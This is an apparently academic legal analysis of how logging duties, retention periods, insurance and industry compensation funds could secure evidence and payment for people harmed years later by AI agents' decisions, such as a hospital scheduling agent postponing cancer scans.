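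The Act lets authorities, but not injured people, demand the logs. However, Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. Mahale argues that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, although nobody yet has to keep a log that could support the explanation. The right may have little effect for now, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet either.

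The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all the logging and documentation duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

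Case A's developer released its agent in January 2027, so this exemption would apply even if the agent were high-risk. If a public hospital counts as a public authority, the logging duty would apply to its agent from August 2030 at the latest, more than three years after the agent postponed the scans. The exemption also gives developers a reason to avoid redesigning old systems, or to describe a redesign as a minor update.

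The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a technical standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), that is supposed to fill in the details of Article 12. Public consultation on the draft began on 28 May 2026 (CEN, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) and, according to Mahale, ran until 20 August. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes it as the European counterpart of an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Neither standard was final in June.

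The draft has clauses on which events to log and how to protect the log. Its clause on storage and retention is less than a page long, so it can hardly set out a detailed schedule of retention periods for different kinds of harm. Mahale found that the Commission, in requesting the standard, asked only that it cover the elements of Article 12, which leaves the contents of most logs open.

### Is Case A's agent high-risk?

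The law probably should not require agents' logs to be kept for years. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify systems that prioritise emergency department patients as high-risk, but not systems that schedule medical appointments, because scheduling does not relate to life-threatening emergencies. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

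The patients' better argument is that the agent is a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that AI is also high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. EU law usually requires that approval for software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An agent that reads a patient's notes and rates her follow-up as routine arguably supplies such information, while one that only finds a free slot does not. If the argument succeeded, the logging duty would start in August 2028 at the earliest. By then the Commission may have reduced the duty for medical devices, since the 2026 regulation lets it limit duties that other product laws already cover equally well.

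An agent's classification depends on the purpose its developer intends, as shown by the instructions and marketing. A developer that sells its agent as a calendar tool may therefore avoid the duty even if hospitals use it to judge urgency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines limit such avoidance by treating linked agents as a single high-risk system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would cover a scheduling agent inside an emergency triage system, but not the one in Case A.

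Case B's coding agent is further from the Annex III list, which does not mention writing payroll software. The Act would therefore not require a log in either test case.

### What six months would lose

Even if the Act's duties had applied to Case A from the start, the log could have disappeared long before anyone needed it. The table shows the timeline for the German patient whose scan the agent postponed in March 2027.

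| Date | Event | Must the log still exist? | Must the documentation still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent postpones the scan | Yes | Yes |
| September 2027 | Six months end | No | Yes |
| June 2032 | Doctors find the cancer | No | Yes |
| April 2034 | She learns of the defect and the developer | No | Yes |
| January 2037 | Ordinary ten-year longstop | No | Duty ends |
| January 2052 | 25-year longstop for latent injuries | No | No |

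The log could be deleted almost five years before the diagnosis. The documentation would last until the ordinary longstop, because its ten-year retention period and the ten-year longstop both run from the agent's release. It might show how the developer meant the agent to rank referrals, but not why the agent ranked this one as routine.

A log meant to support claims like the patient's has to be kept until the longstop, because nobody can tell in 2027 which entries a patient will need in 2034. Three years, the length of the directive's discovery period, would be too short. That period begins only when the patient knows the relevant facts, which for her is seven years after the agent acted.

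Six months is also too short for warning people. If the agent postponed the 10,000 scans evenly over 2027 and the hospital discovered the fault in April 2028, the hospital could use the log to identify only the patients from October onwards, about 2,500 of them. It would have to find the other 7,500 from its booking system, if that system shows which changes the agent made. With a two-year log, the hospital could identify all 10,000 while doctors could still help.

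### Duties in the United States and England

No general federal law in the United States requires logs of what AI agents do, but rules for particular fields require some similar records. The federal health privacy rules, HIPAA, require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Hospitals must also keep required security documentation for six years, though lawyers disagree about whether this includes the activity records. These records would usually show that an agent had opened a patient's file, but not what it had concluded from the notes in it.

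Since October 2025, California has gone further for employment by requiring employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A job applicant rejected by a hiring agent is therefore better protected against lost evidence than a patient whose scan an agent postpones.

The AI Act does not apply in England, so the rules on patient records matter more there. National Health Service guidance sets a minimum retention period of eight years for most adult records and normally 30 years for cancer records. German doctors must keep a patient's file for ten years after treatment ends. A clerk's note in the file explaining why he postponed a scan is therefore kept for years, but an agent's reasons for the same decision may exist only in a log that the hospital deletes after six months. A legislature could reduce this difference without a special AI law by making an agent's reasons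 for a medical decision part of the patient's file.

### How other industries keep records

Lawmakers have set retention periods for many other records, and the periods vary mainly with how soon people notice the harm.

| Record | What it contains | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' exposure records (United States) | Measurements of toxic substances and of workers' contact with them | 30 years | Diseases can take decades to appear |
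| Blood donations (European Union) | The link between each donor and patient | 30 years | Infections can surface late |
| Broker-dealer records (United States) | Orders, messages and accounts | Mostly three or six years | Regulators need to reconstruct trades |
| Flight data recorders (United States) | Speed, altitude and control movements | Last 25 hours of operation; at least 60 days after an accident | Investigators need to explain crashes |
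| Car event data recorders (United States) | Speed and braking in the seconds around a crash | No fixed period; an airbag crash locks the data | Investigators need to explain crashes |

The closest model for latent harm is the 1980 American rule on workplace exposure records, 29 CFR 1910.1020. Employers must keep exposure records for 30 years, and medical records for the length of the worker's employment plus 30 years. They must normally give workers access to the records within 15 working days of a request. They may discard laboratory worksheets after one year if they keep the results, the sampling method and a summary of the background data. A similar rule for agents could let companies discard bulky technical data early if they keep the agent's inputs, decision and version number.

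Recorders in aircraft and cars store much more detail for much less time, which works because people notice a crash immediately. German law takes the same approach to cars with automated driving. It requires data on whether the human or the software was in control to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. When an agent postpones a scan, no visible event prompts anyone to save the data, so a retention period as short as those for vehicles suits such an agent badly.

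Broker-dealer rules are also useful because they deal with companies that may want to alter their own records. A firm must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can change or keep a complete trail of every change. It must also arrange for an outside party or a designated executive to give regulators access. The rules still needed enforcement, and from late 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined firms more than $2 billion in total for failing to keep business messages that staff had sent on personal phones and apps.

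### The case for a mandate

A patient in Case A cannot create any evidence about the agent's decision, because she does not see it happen and may not know that the hospital uses an agent. By comparison, a worker who breathes dust may remember it, and a patient who takes pills may keep the box. Only the developer and the hospital can record the agent's decision, and they may benefit if no record exists.

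Under the earlier division of Case A's patients by length of delay, the defendant would pay €18 million if there were a record of each delay and nothing if there were not. A lawful deletion routine could therefore save the defendant €18 million, even if its managers adopted the routine only to protect privacy.

Even a careful company may not keep its logs voluntarily, although it would benefit from any that clear it. It has to decide whether to keep them in 2027, before it knows whether its agent is faulty. It also risks little by deleting them, since courts generally do not penalise routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit.

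Srinivasan makes a similar argument about chains of agents from several companies. She wants regulators to require a record each time one agent passes work to another, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity, because even a perfect log can't show who is responsible if the agent can't be identified. Engineers have already written common conventions for tracing agents' actions, and she argues that the law still needs to require their use. Her argument is persuasive for the example in which one agent returned an empty file to another, since no single company could reconstruct that exchange alone.

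Mandatory logs would also help people who never sue. A hospital that reviews a year of its agent's decisions may notice that cancer follow-ups are being missed, and the agent's developer can then look for the same pattern at other hospitals.

### Privacy and the ChatGPT order

A copyright dispute best shows what mass retention involves. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT conversations that might reproduce their articles. According to *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (Wang, 2025), they alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its output logs since the month the Times sued. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order* (Wang, 2025), a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete,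 even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (OpenAI, 2025) that the preservation order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users, who could no longer control whether the company kept their conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein refused to narrow the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete conversations because they might be infringing copyright. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), but the company still had to preserve what it had already saved.

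The publishers then asked for 120 million of the logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it expected to take about 12 weeks to anonymise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later argued that 99.99 per cent of the requested conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would mean that about 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant. The court still ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Stein considered that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order adequately protected users' privacy. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

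The case supports the privacy objection. A court could order the company to keep people's chatbot conversations about their health or marriage and give a sample to the other side's lawyers, even though those people had no part in the dispute over newspaper articles. Any law that makes companies store more data also makes more data available for later lawsuits on unrelated subjects. A logging statute should therefore restrict who may use the logs and for what.

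The comparison with Case A has limits, however. If the hospital's agent makes 500,000 booking decisions a year, the 10,000 wrong ones are 2 per cent of the log, which is 200 times the share that OpenAI estimated was relevant. The hospital also holds most of this medical information in its patient files. Preservation orders like the ChatGPT one cannot replace a retention law, because courts make them after a lawsuit starts, and an order made in 2034 could not bring back what the hospital deleted in 2027.

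European data protection law limits how long personal data can be kept, so a hospital that kept every log for 25 years just in case someone sued would be in a weak position. A statute that set the period would give the hospital a legal basis, but the statute itself would have to be proportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep data about everyone's communications for six months to two years, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. A duty to log every agent's dealings with everyone might fail for similar reasons, but one limited to decisions that can injure people would be much easier to defend. Mahale wants logs kept as long as the technical documentation but leaves the question of proportionality open.

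### Security, cost and the willingness to look

Keeping logs for years can also harm people, because the records in them can be stolen. In 2020, a criminal blackmailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, with notes stolen from its database. An agent's log that contains copies of medical notes gives thieves a second place to steal them from. A hospital can reduce this risk by logging only a digital fingerprint of each document and a pointer to the patient's file, but it must then keep the version that the agent read.

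The cost of storage is a weaker objection. Suppose each of the 500,000 booking decisions produces 100 kilobytes of text, including the notes the agent read. A year's log is then

500,000 × 100 kilobytes = 50 gigabytes

Archive storage may take hours to read. If it costs a tenth of a cent per gigabyte each month, keeping one gigabyte for 25 years costs 30 cents (0.1 cent × 12 months × 25 years).

| What the hospital or developer stores | Size | Cost of one copy for 25 years |
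|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 32 bytes per decision | 16 megabytes | Less than 1 cent |
| Text log, 100 kilobytes per decision | 50 gigabytes | $15 |
| Screenshots, 10 megabytes per decision | 5 terabytes | $1,500 |
| Full word probabilities, 400 megabytes per decision | 200 terabytes | $60,000 |
| One copy of a large model | 2 terabytes | $600 |

The probabilities take up so much space because the model assigns one to every token in its vocabulary each time it writes a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two bytes per probability and 2,000 tokens of output, one decision produces 400 megabytes. Case A's patients could do without the probabilities. Storage that a computer can read immediately might cost twenty times as much, but keeping the text log for 25 years would still cost only $300.

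Most of the expense would be for staff to control access, renew the encryption, answer requests from patients and check that old files still open. If this cost an average company €2,000 a year, a duty on 100,000 companies would cost €200 million a year, about as much as the harm in thirteen cases like Case A. That expense is a good reason not to require every company with a calendar agent to keep its logs for decades.

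Companies may also look less closely for faults if whatever they find can be used against them. A developer might stop its agent from writing down reasons, or tell engineers not to study old decisions. Other industries have reduced this danger by protecting safety investigations while keeping the original records available. American law restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings in lawsuits. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can keep certain analyses of its mistakes confidential, but the patient's original medical record does not become confidential as a result. A similar rule for agents would protect an engineer's report on why scans were late, while patients could still obtain the log.

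A minimum list of what logs must contain would also stop companies from avoiding liability by logging less. It could not make them read their logs, although a court might find a hospital careless for ignoring them.

### Four ways to write the rule

A legislature could let courts presume facts against a company that has no records, instead of requiring companies to keep logs. Suppose a court presumed that all 150 patients in Case A had waited more than a year. Each would have a 67 per cent probability of causation, and the defendant would owe €45 million. With the log, the defendant could show that only 60 patients had waited that long, and it would owe €18 million. Keeping the log would save the defendant €27 million, whereas at present it has an incentive to delete it.

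This design leaves companies free to delete data when privacy matters more to them than the risk of a lawsuit. But it works only if companies know in advance what to keep, and it may scare cautious ones into keeping everything. It has little effect on a start-up that expects to close before anyone sues. A presumption also does not help the hospital in 2028, when it needs the names of patients to call back.

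Requiring every agent's logs to be kept for a short period, perhaps two years, would meet that need. The hospital could find all 10,000 patients in April 2028, but the log from March 2027 could disappear in March 2029, before the first late-stage cancers. In Case B, the company's record of its instructions to the coding agent could be gone two years before the attack. The rule is simple and treats all companies alike, but it covers millions of harmless interactions while missing most latent harm, so it faces the strongest privacy objection.

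A third design would tie the retention period to the risk and the longstop. The law would require ten years of logs for agents that can contribute to physical injury, and 25 years for those that can contribute to slow-developing injuries. The test should be what the agent can do, because a test based on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses would leave out Case A. The period should also run from each action rather than from the agent's release. Otherwise, a developer could soon delete the record of a decision made in the agent's ninth year, even though negligence claims over that decision may remain possible long afterwards.

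Under this rule, the German patient's log would still exist after her longstop in January 2037. The second patient, whose tumour first appears in 2039, would also have a record. The rule would probably not cover Case B, where the loss is mainly financial. That omission is defensible for the company, which can keep its own records and demand others in its contract with the developer. It is harder on the employees whose data the attacker stole, because they had no say in that contract.

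The fourth design would require long storage of each model version and of the logs' fingerprints, while an independent depositary held the logs' contents in encrypted form. The depositary would release a patient's entries to her or to a court. Someone else could hold the key, so that a thief would have to break into both places to read the logs. In Case A, the design would preserve the patient's record and let experts in 2034 test it by running the old model on the saved inputs. In Case B, if the rule covered coding agents, experts could rerun the old agent on its original instructions.

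Parts of this design already exist. Businesses have long deposited source code with outside custodians in case a supplier fails, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (numerical settings) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The log's contents must still be kept, because nobody can reconstruct a lost log from its fingerprint.

| Design | Case A: finding patients in 2028 | Case A: evidence in 2034 | Case B: evidence in 2031 |
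|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption, no logging duty | Only what the hospital chose to keep | A log, or a presumption in its place | The code history and whatever the company kept |
| Two years for every agent | All 10,000 | No log | The code history |
| Period tied to risk and longstop | All 10,000 | The log, but perhaps no working model | Probably only the code history |
| Stored models, fingerprints and deposited contents | All 10,000 | The log and a working model | The code history, instructions and model, if covered |

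The third and fourth designs work well together, because one determines which agents need long records and the other how to keep them safely. For low-risk agents, a presumption seems enough, as long as lawmakers publish a short list of what companies need to record.

A depositary would have to stay in business for up to 25 years, which is longer than many developers will last. If developers paid it an annual fee, the money would stop when a developer closed, so the law would have to require payment in advance or a shared fund.

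## Who pays if the company is gone or no claim can be proved?

A patient in Case A could have a complete log, a favourable rule on causation and years left to sue, and still collect nothing because the developer has gone out of business. If a young software company has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 48 per cent chance of surviving the seven years from the postponed scan in 2027 to a lawsuit in 2034, and a 7 per cent chance of surviving 25 years. For a company with a 5 per cent annual risk, the figures are 70 and 28 per cent.

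A company that survives may still be unable to pay. Its owners may have taken out the profits long before the first cancer appeared, and because one fault injures many people, the claims can bankrupt it. Secured lenders then usually collect first, and the patients share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this inability to pay among the reasons companies take too little care. A developer with €2 million in assets can lose only that amount, even if it causes €15 million of harm.

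Public hospitals rarely disappear, so Case A's patients face this problem mainly if a private clinic used the agent or if they can prove a claim only against the developer.

### Suing a company that no longer exists

In England, a person with a personal injury claim can ask a court at any time to restore a dissolved company to the register. Claimants usually do this to reach the company's old insurer, though since 2016 they have often been able to sue the insurer directly. In Delaware, where many American companies register, a company can normally be sued for three years after it dissolves. But in *Krafft-Murphy* (2013), which involved asbestos claims against a plastering contractor dissolved in 1999, the state's supreme court held that unused insurance counts as the company's property. Claimants could therefore reach it through a court-appointed receiver even after the three years.

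Patients can be worse off if a failed developer's business is sold than if it closes. A buyer that takes only the code and customer contracts does not normally take on the developer's old liabilities. The agent might therefore still be booking scans in 2034 under a new owner that is not liable for the agent's 2027 mistakes.

Sometimes nobody knows who was behind the agent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legal person. This would help in 2034 only if the registry still had its entries from 2027, and the legal person named there might be unable to pay.

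Under Article 8(3) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a patient who cannot identify a responsible company established in the Union can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. However, the article requires only a name, so a distributor can apparently avoid liability by naming a bankrupt company.

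### Which year's insurance pays

The best hope of payment from a failed company is often its insurance, but whether that covers a late claim depends on the type of policy. An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen during its term, however much later the victim sues, while a claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive during its term. Under asbestos companies' occurrence policies from the 1950s and 1960s, insurers were still paying victims decades later.

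With a slow disease, it can be hard to say when the injury happened. In *Keene v Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court held that any insurer whose policy was in force between a worker's first exposure to asbestos and the appearance of the disease could be liable. In *Durham v BAI* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that insurers whose employers' policies were in force when workers breathed in the asbestos had to pay for mesothelioma that developed much later. Case A's patients could use *Keene* to argue that the injury began when a treatable tumour started to grow unchecked.

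Suppose a patient sues Case A's developer in 2034.

| Developer's insurance | Does it cover her claim? |
|---|---|
| Occurrence policy for 2027 | Yes, if her injury began that year |
| Claims-made policy renewed every year until 2034 | Yes, if the 2034 policy still covers AI and acts from 2027 |
| Claims-made policy that ended when the developer closed in 2029 | No |
| The same policy with five more years to report claims | Only if she claims before the five years end |

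French law requires claims-made liability policies to cover claims made for at least five years after the policy ends. That would be enough for some of Case A's patients, but not for someone whose tumour first appears in 2039.

### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, so ordinary liability policies covered many AI losses by default. Insurance Journal's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) reports that this began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives the drafters' summary of the forms. One form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising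 out of generative AI. Another removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a company's products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. An appointment agent built on a language model would fit that definition, so an insurer that added the exclusion could refuse to pay for the cancers in Case A.

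*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a broader exclusion that W. R. Berkley filed in late 2025 for professional and directors' liability, and filings by AIG, Great American and others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that American regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such forms. Approval lets an insurer use a form but does not show how many policies contain it.

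Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). This helps the company in Case B, which suffered an ordinary break-in, more than the patients in Case A, because cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury. Even under a cyber policy, a loss may be hard to classify if an agent caused it using access the company deliberately gave it.

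Insurance executives disagree about how far exclusions should go. Evan Greenberg, CEO of the insurer Chubb, expects a combination of clarifications, exclusions and separate AI policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (2026). John Doyle, CEO of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

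Companies can also buy insurance made for AI. Leung and colleagues list a liability policy that Armilla launched in April 2025, whose limit rose to $25 million in January 2026; one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with a $50 million limit; and one for small businesses that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched in March 2026. Their list is based largely on public statements, not on the contracts, so it cannot show which claims these insurers would pay. A $50 million policy could cover Case A's €15 million of harm, but not the €750 million that the same fault would cause at fifty hospitals.

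The move to separate AI policies may be bad for people whose injuries appear late. Insurers are removing AI coverage from American general liability policies, which are mostly occurrence policies. Technology and professional liability policies are mostly claims-made, and AI policies modelled on them probably will be too. A developer could therefore have good AI insurance for as long as it operates and still leave no insurance to pay a patient who sues after it closes.

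Compensation also depends on how insurers count events, because policies often limit the payout for each one. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. An insurer could treat Case A's 10,000 postponements as one event because they share a fault. With a limit of €2 million per event, 150 patients would then get about €13,300 each.

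### Compensation outside the ordinary lawsuit

Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It was still profitable but faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more from people who were not yet ill. Its reorganisation plan created a trust, which opened in 1988 with shares in the company, bonds and insurance money. The trust made offers without a trial to claimants who showed a diagnosis and exposure to the company's products. It has paid more than $4 billion.

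The trust's planners had expected up to 100,000 claims over its lifetime, but about 150,000 had arrived by 1990. It had paid the first claimants in full and soon ran short of cash. After a reorganisation in 1995 it paid 10 per cent of each claim's value, and from 2001 only 5 per cent, so a mesothelioma claim valued at $350,000 brought $17,500. The percentage has since changed but stayed in single digits. Because claims were easy to prove, the trust also attracted weak ones, and in 2005 it stopped accepting reports from several doctors who had diagnosed lung disease in large numbers of people.

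In response, Congress wrote rules in 1994 for later asbestos trusts. They require a representative for people who have not yet fallen ill and broadly equal treatment of present and future claims. The rules cover only asbestos, so a bankrupt AI developer could not use them.

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, and it began work in 1988. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) puts its payments at over $4 billion, based on a study that ends in 2019, and the total has since passed $5 billion. Claimants do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. An official table lists injuries and time windows, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome between 3 and 42 days after a flu vaccine. If an injury fits the table, the program presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the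 claimant must prove causation on the balance of probabilities.

The programme's limits on compensation for death and for pain and suffering have been $250,000 each since 1986. Many cases take years, although Congress wanted decisions within 240 days. The time limit is a bigger problem for latent harm, because claimants have three years from the first symptom to file, even if nobody could yet have connected that symptom with a vaccine. Melissa Cloer, a doctor, had her first symptoms of multiple sclerosis in 1997 and learned of a possible link to a hepatitis B vaccine in 2004. In *Cloer v Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2011), a federal appeals court held that her claim was too late. An AI fund with the same rule would exclude many of the people it was meant to help.

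For nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large reactor to buy the maximum available private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which raises the total to about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about anything above it. The same insurance covers other companies that may be liable, such as the reactor's designer, so victims do not have to work out which company can pay.

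If claims may exceed the cap, the act also requires the court to set money aside for illnesses that people may discover only later. But claimants must still prove what caused their illnesses. Insurers paid about $71 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, much of it to evacuated families and nearby businesses. About 2,000 residents who blamed cancers and other illnesses on the accident lost in court because they could not prove that they had received enough radiation to cause them.

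### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance, and in 2020 the European Parliament proposed the same for operators of high-risk AI. The proposal would have capped payments for deaths and injuries at €2 million per operation of a system, but the Commission never took it up.

Compulsory insurance does not change what a patient must prove, since an insurer pays only what its customer owes. It can, however, reward careful companies. Trout and colleagues suggest pricing policies partly on tests of the agent itself, because past claims soon become a poor guide to a fast-changing technology. In simplified form, their price is

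premium = expected claims / (1 − profit margin)

In Case A, 10,000 postponements caused €15 million of harm, an average of €1,500 each. Suppose one developer's agent wrongly postpones 10 scans per million bookings, another developer's agent wrongly postpones 60, and insurers take a 25 per cent margin. The first developer would pay €20,000 per million bookings and the second €120,000.

This works only if companies are liable for the harm they cause. If courts require proof that a fault doubled the risk, and a typical fault raises it by only half, the insurer expects to pay nothing to either agent's victims. Both premiums would be close to zero, and neither developer would save anything by being careful. Proportional liability would restore the difference between the premiums.

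Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes (moral hazard). Trout thinks insurers can overcome this by inspecting the companies they cover, charging deductibles and refusing bad risks. But he expects insurers to do more good for catastrophes than for ordinary product accidents because, he argues, buyers already punish makers of dangerous products. He would therefore require insurance only for catastrophic AI risks, preferably through an insurer that the developers own together. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.) His reason for leaving out product accidents seems weak for latent harm, since hospitals buying a dangerous agent in 2027 cannot react to cancers that doctors will find in 2031.

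A stronger objection to mandatory insurance is that it lets insurers decide who may operate. If no insurer will cover a new kind of agent, requiring insurance amounts to banning it. A legislature could reduce this danger by setting a moderate minimum level of cover and creating a shared pool for developers whom no insurer accepts. To protect people whose injuries appear late, it would also have to require occurrence cover, or claims-made cover with a reporting period as long as the longstop.

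### A fund paid for by the industry

Haykel considers no-fault funds for harm from AI agents, which would not require injured people to show who was to blame. A fund would only have to check that harm occurred and falls in a covered category. That is simple when an agent spends someone's money without permission. In Case A, the fund would still face the hardest question, which is which cancers to attribute to the agent. It could decide this by rule, using a table like the vaccine programme's.

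Haykel objects that nobody has enough data to set the contributions to such a fund, that the safest companies may stay out to avoid paying for others' mistakes, and that members may become careless. He suggests collecting incident reports and starting with pilot schemes in narrow fields. Compulsory membership would stop safe companies from leaving. To give members a reason to stay careful, the fund could pay victims first and then recover the money from the company responsible, as the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can do with polluters. But a fund can't recover anything from a developer that has closed, so it should also charge more to companies whose agents do badly in tests.

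Article 8(5) of the Product Liability Directive lets member states use existing sectoral compensation schemes, or create new ones, for victims who cannot obtain compensation because nobody can be held liable or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. These schemes should preferably not use public revenue. Member states do not have to provide them, so patients in one country may have a fund while those in another have none.

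Britain has run a scheme of this type for one disease, mesothelioma, since 2014. A levy on employers' liability insurers funds payments to people with the disease who cannot trace the responsible employer or its insurer. Today's insurers pay for policies that other insurers may have sold decades ago. This is hard on them, but victims whose illness appears late do not depend on any one company's survival.

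### Punitive damages for disasters nobody could pay for

Some disasters would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, proposes charging for such risks in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals a larger danger, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to reflect the disaster that might have happened.

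Suppose an agent had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. If there was a 1 per cent chance of a smaller accident that would reveal the danger, the punitive damages after that accident would be

$10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion

The developer's expected liability before release then includes the full $10 million. A safer design would reduce that liability, so careful companies would pay less if courts estimated the probabilities well.

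*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages is unprecedented and may violate the constitutional right to due process, that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find, and that the awards would give companies an unreliable signal. The constitutional objection is serious because the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident cost $15 million, an award of $1 billion would be about 67 times as much. A statute could make the idea less novel, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

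The developer must also be able to pay the $1 billion, so Weil combines the proposal with compulsory insurance. Some states, including California, would have to change their law because they do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would instead make the government the insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. A government that charged too little would subsidise the most dangerous systems.

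Weil's proposal aims to prevent disasters, not to pay late victims. The person hurt in the smaller accident must still prove what caused that injury, and then normally receives the award. Suppose a court applied the proposal in 2028 in the case of a patient whose operation Case A's agent had cancelled, and added €15 million to the award for the cancers still to come. The 150 cancer patients would get none of that money unless a statute put it into a fund.

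### Case A's 150 patients under insurance and under a fund

Suppose that Case A's hospital was a private clinic, and that both it and the developer closed in 2029, leaving no assets. In one version, the developer had bought the insurance required by law, an occurrence policy for 2027 with a €10 million limit. In another, an industry fund pays €100,000 to anyone whose scan an agent wrongly postponed by at least six months and who then develops late-stage cancer within ten years. All 150 patients meet the fund's conditions.

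| | Insurance, doubled risk required | Insurance, proportional liability | Industry fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each patient must show | The agent probably caused her cancer | The probability that it did | A wrongful delay and a listed cancer |
| Total paid | €0 | €10 million | €15 million |
| Each patient's share | €0 | €66,667 | €100,000 |

The fund pays the most in this example because its contributions come from the whole industry. A levy of one cent per booking would raise €15 million from 1.5 billion bookings. But the fund also pays 100 people who would have been ill anyway, and it needs some record that the agent, not a clerk, postponed the scan. A fund that covered every wrongly delayed scan would avoid arguments about who made the mistake, though AI companies could fairly object to paying for clerks' mistakes.

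The figure of €66,667 depends on the insurer knowing from the start that there will be 150 claims. If it pays €100,000 to each patient in the order in which they sue, the money runs out after the first 100 and the last 50 receive nothing, much as the Manville trust favoured its earliest claimants. A court could instead plan for 200 claims and order a first payment of €50,000 each. If only 150 patients had claimed by the final deadline, each would receive another €16,667. With a 25-year longstop, they might wait until 2052 for the second payment.
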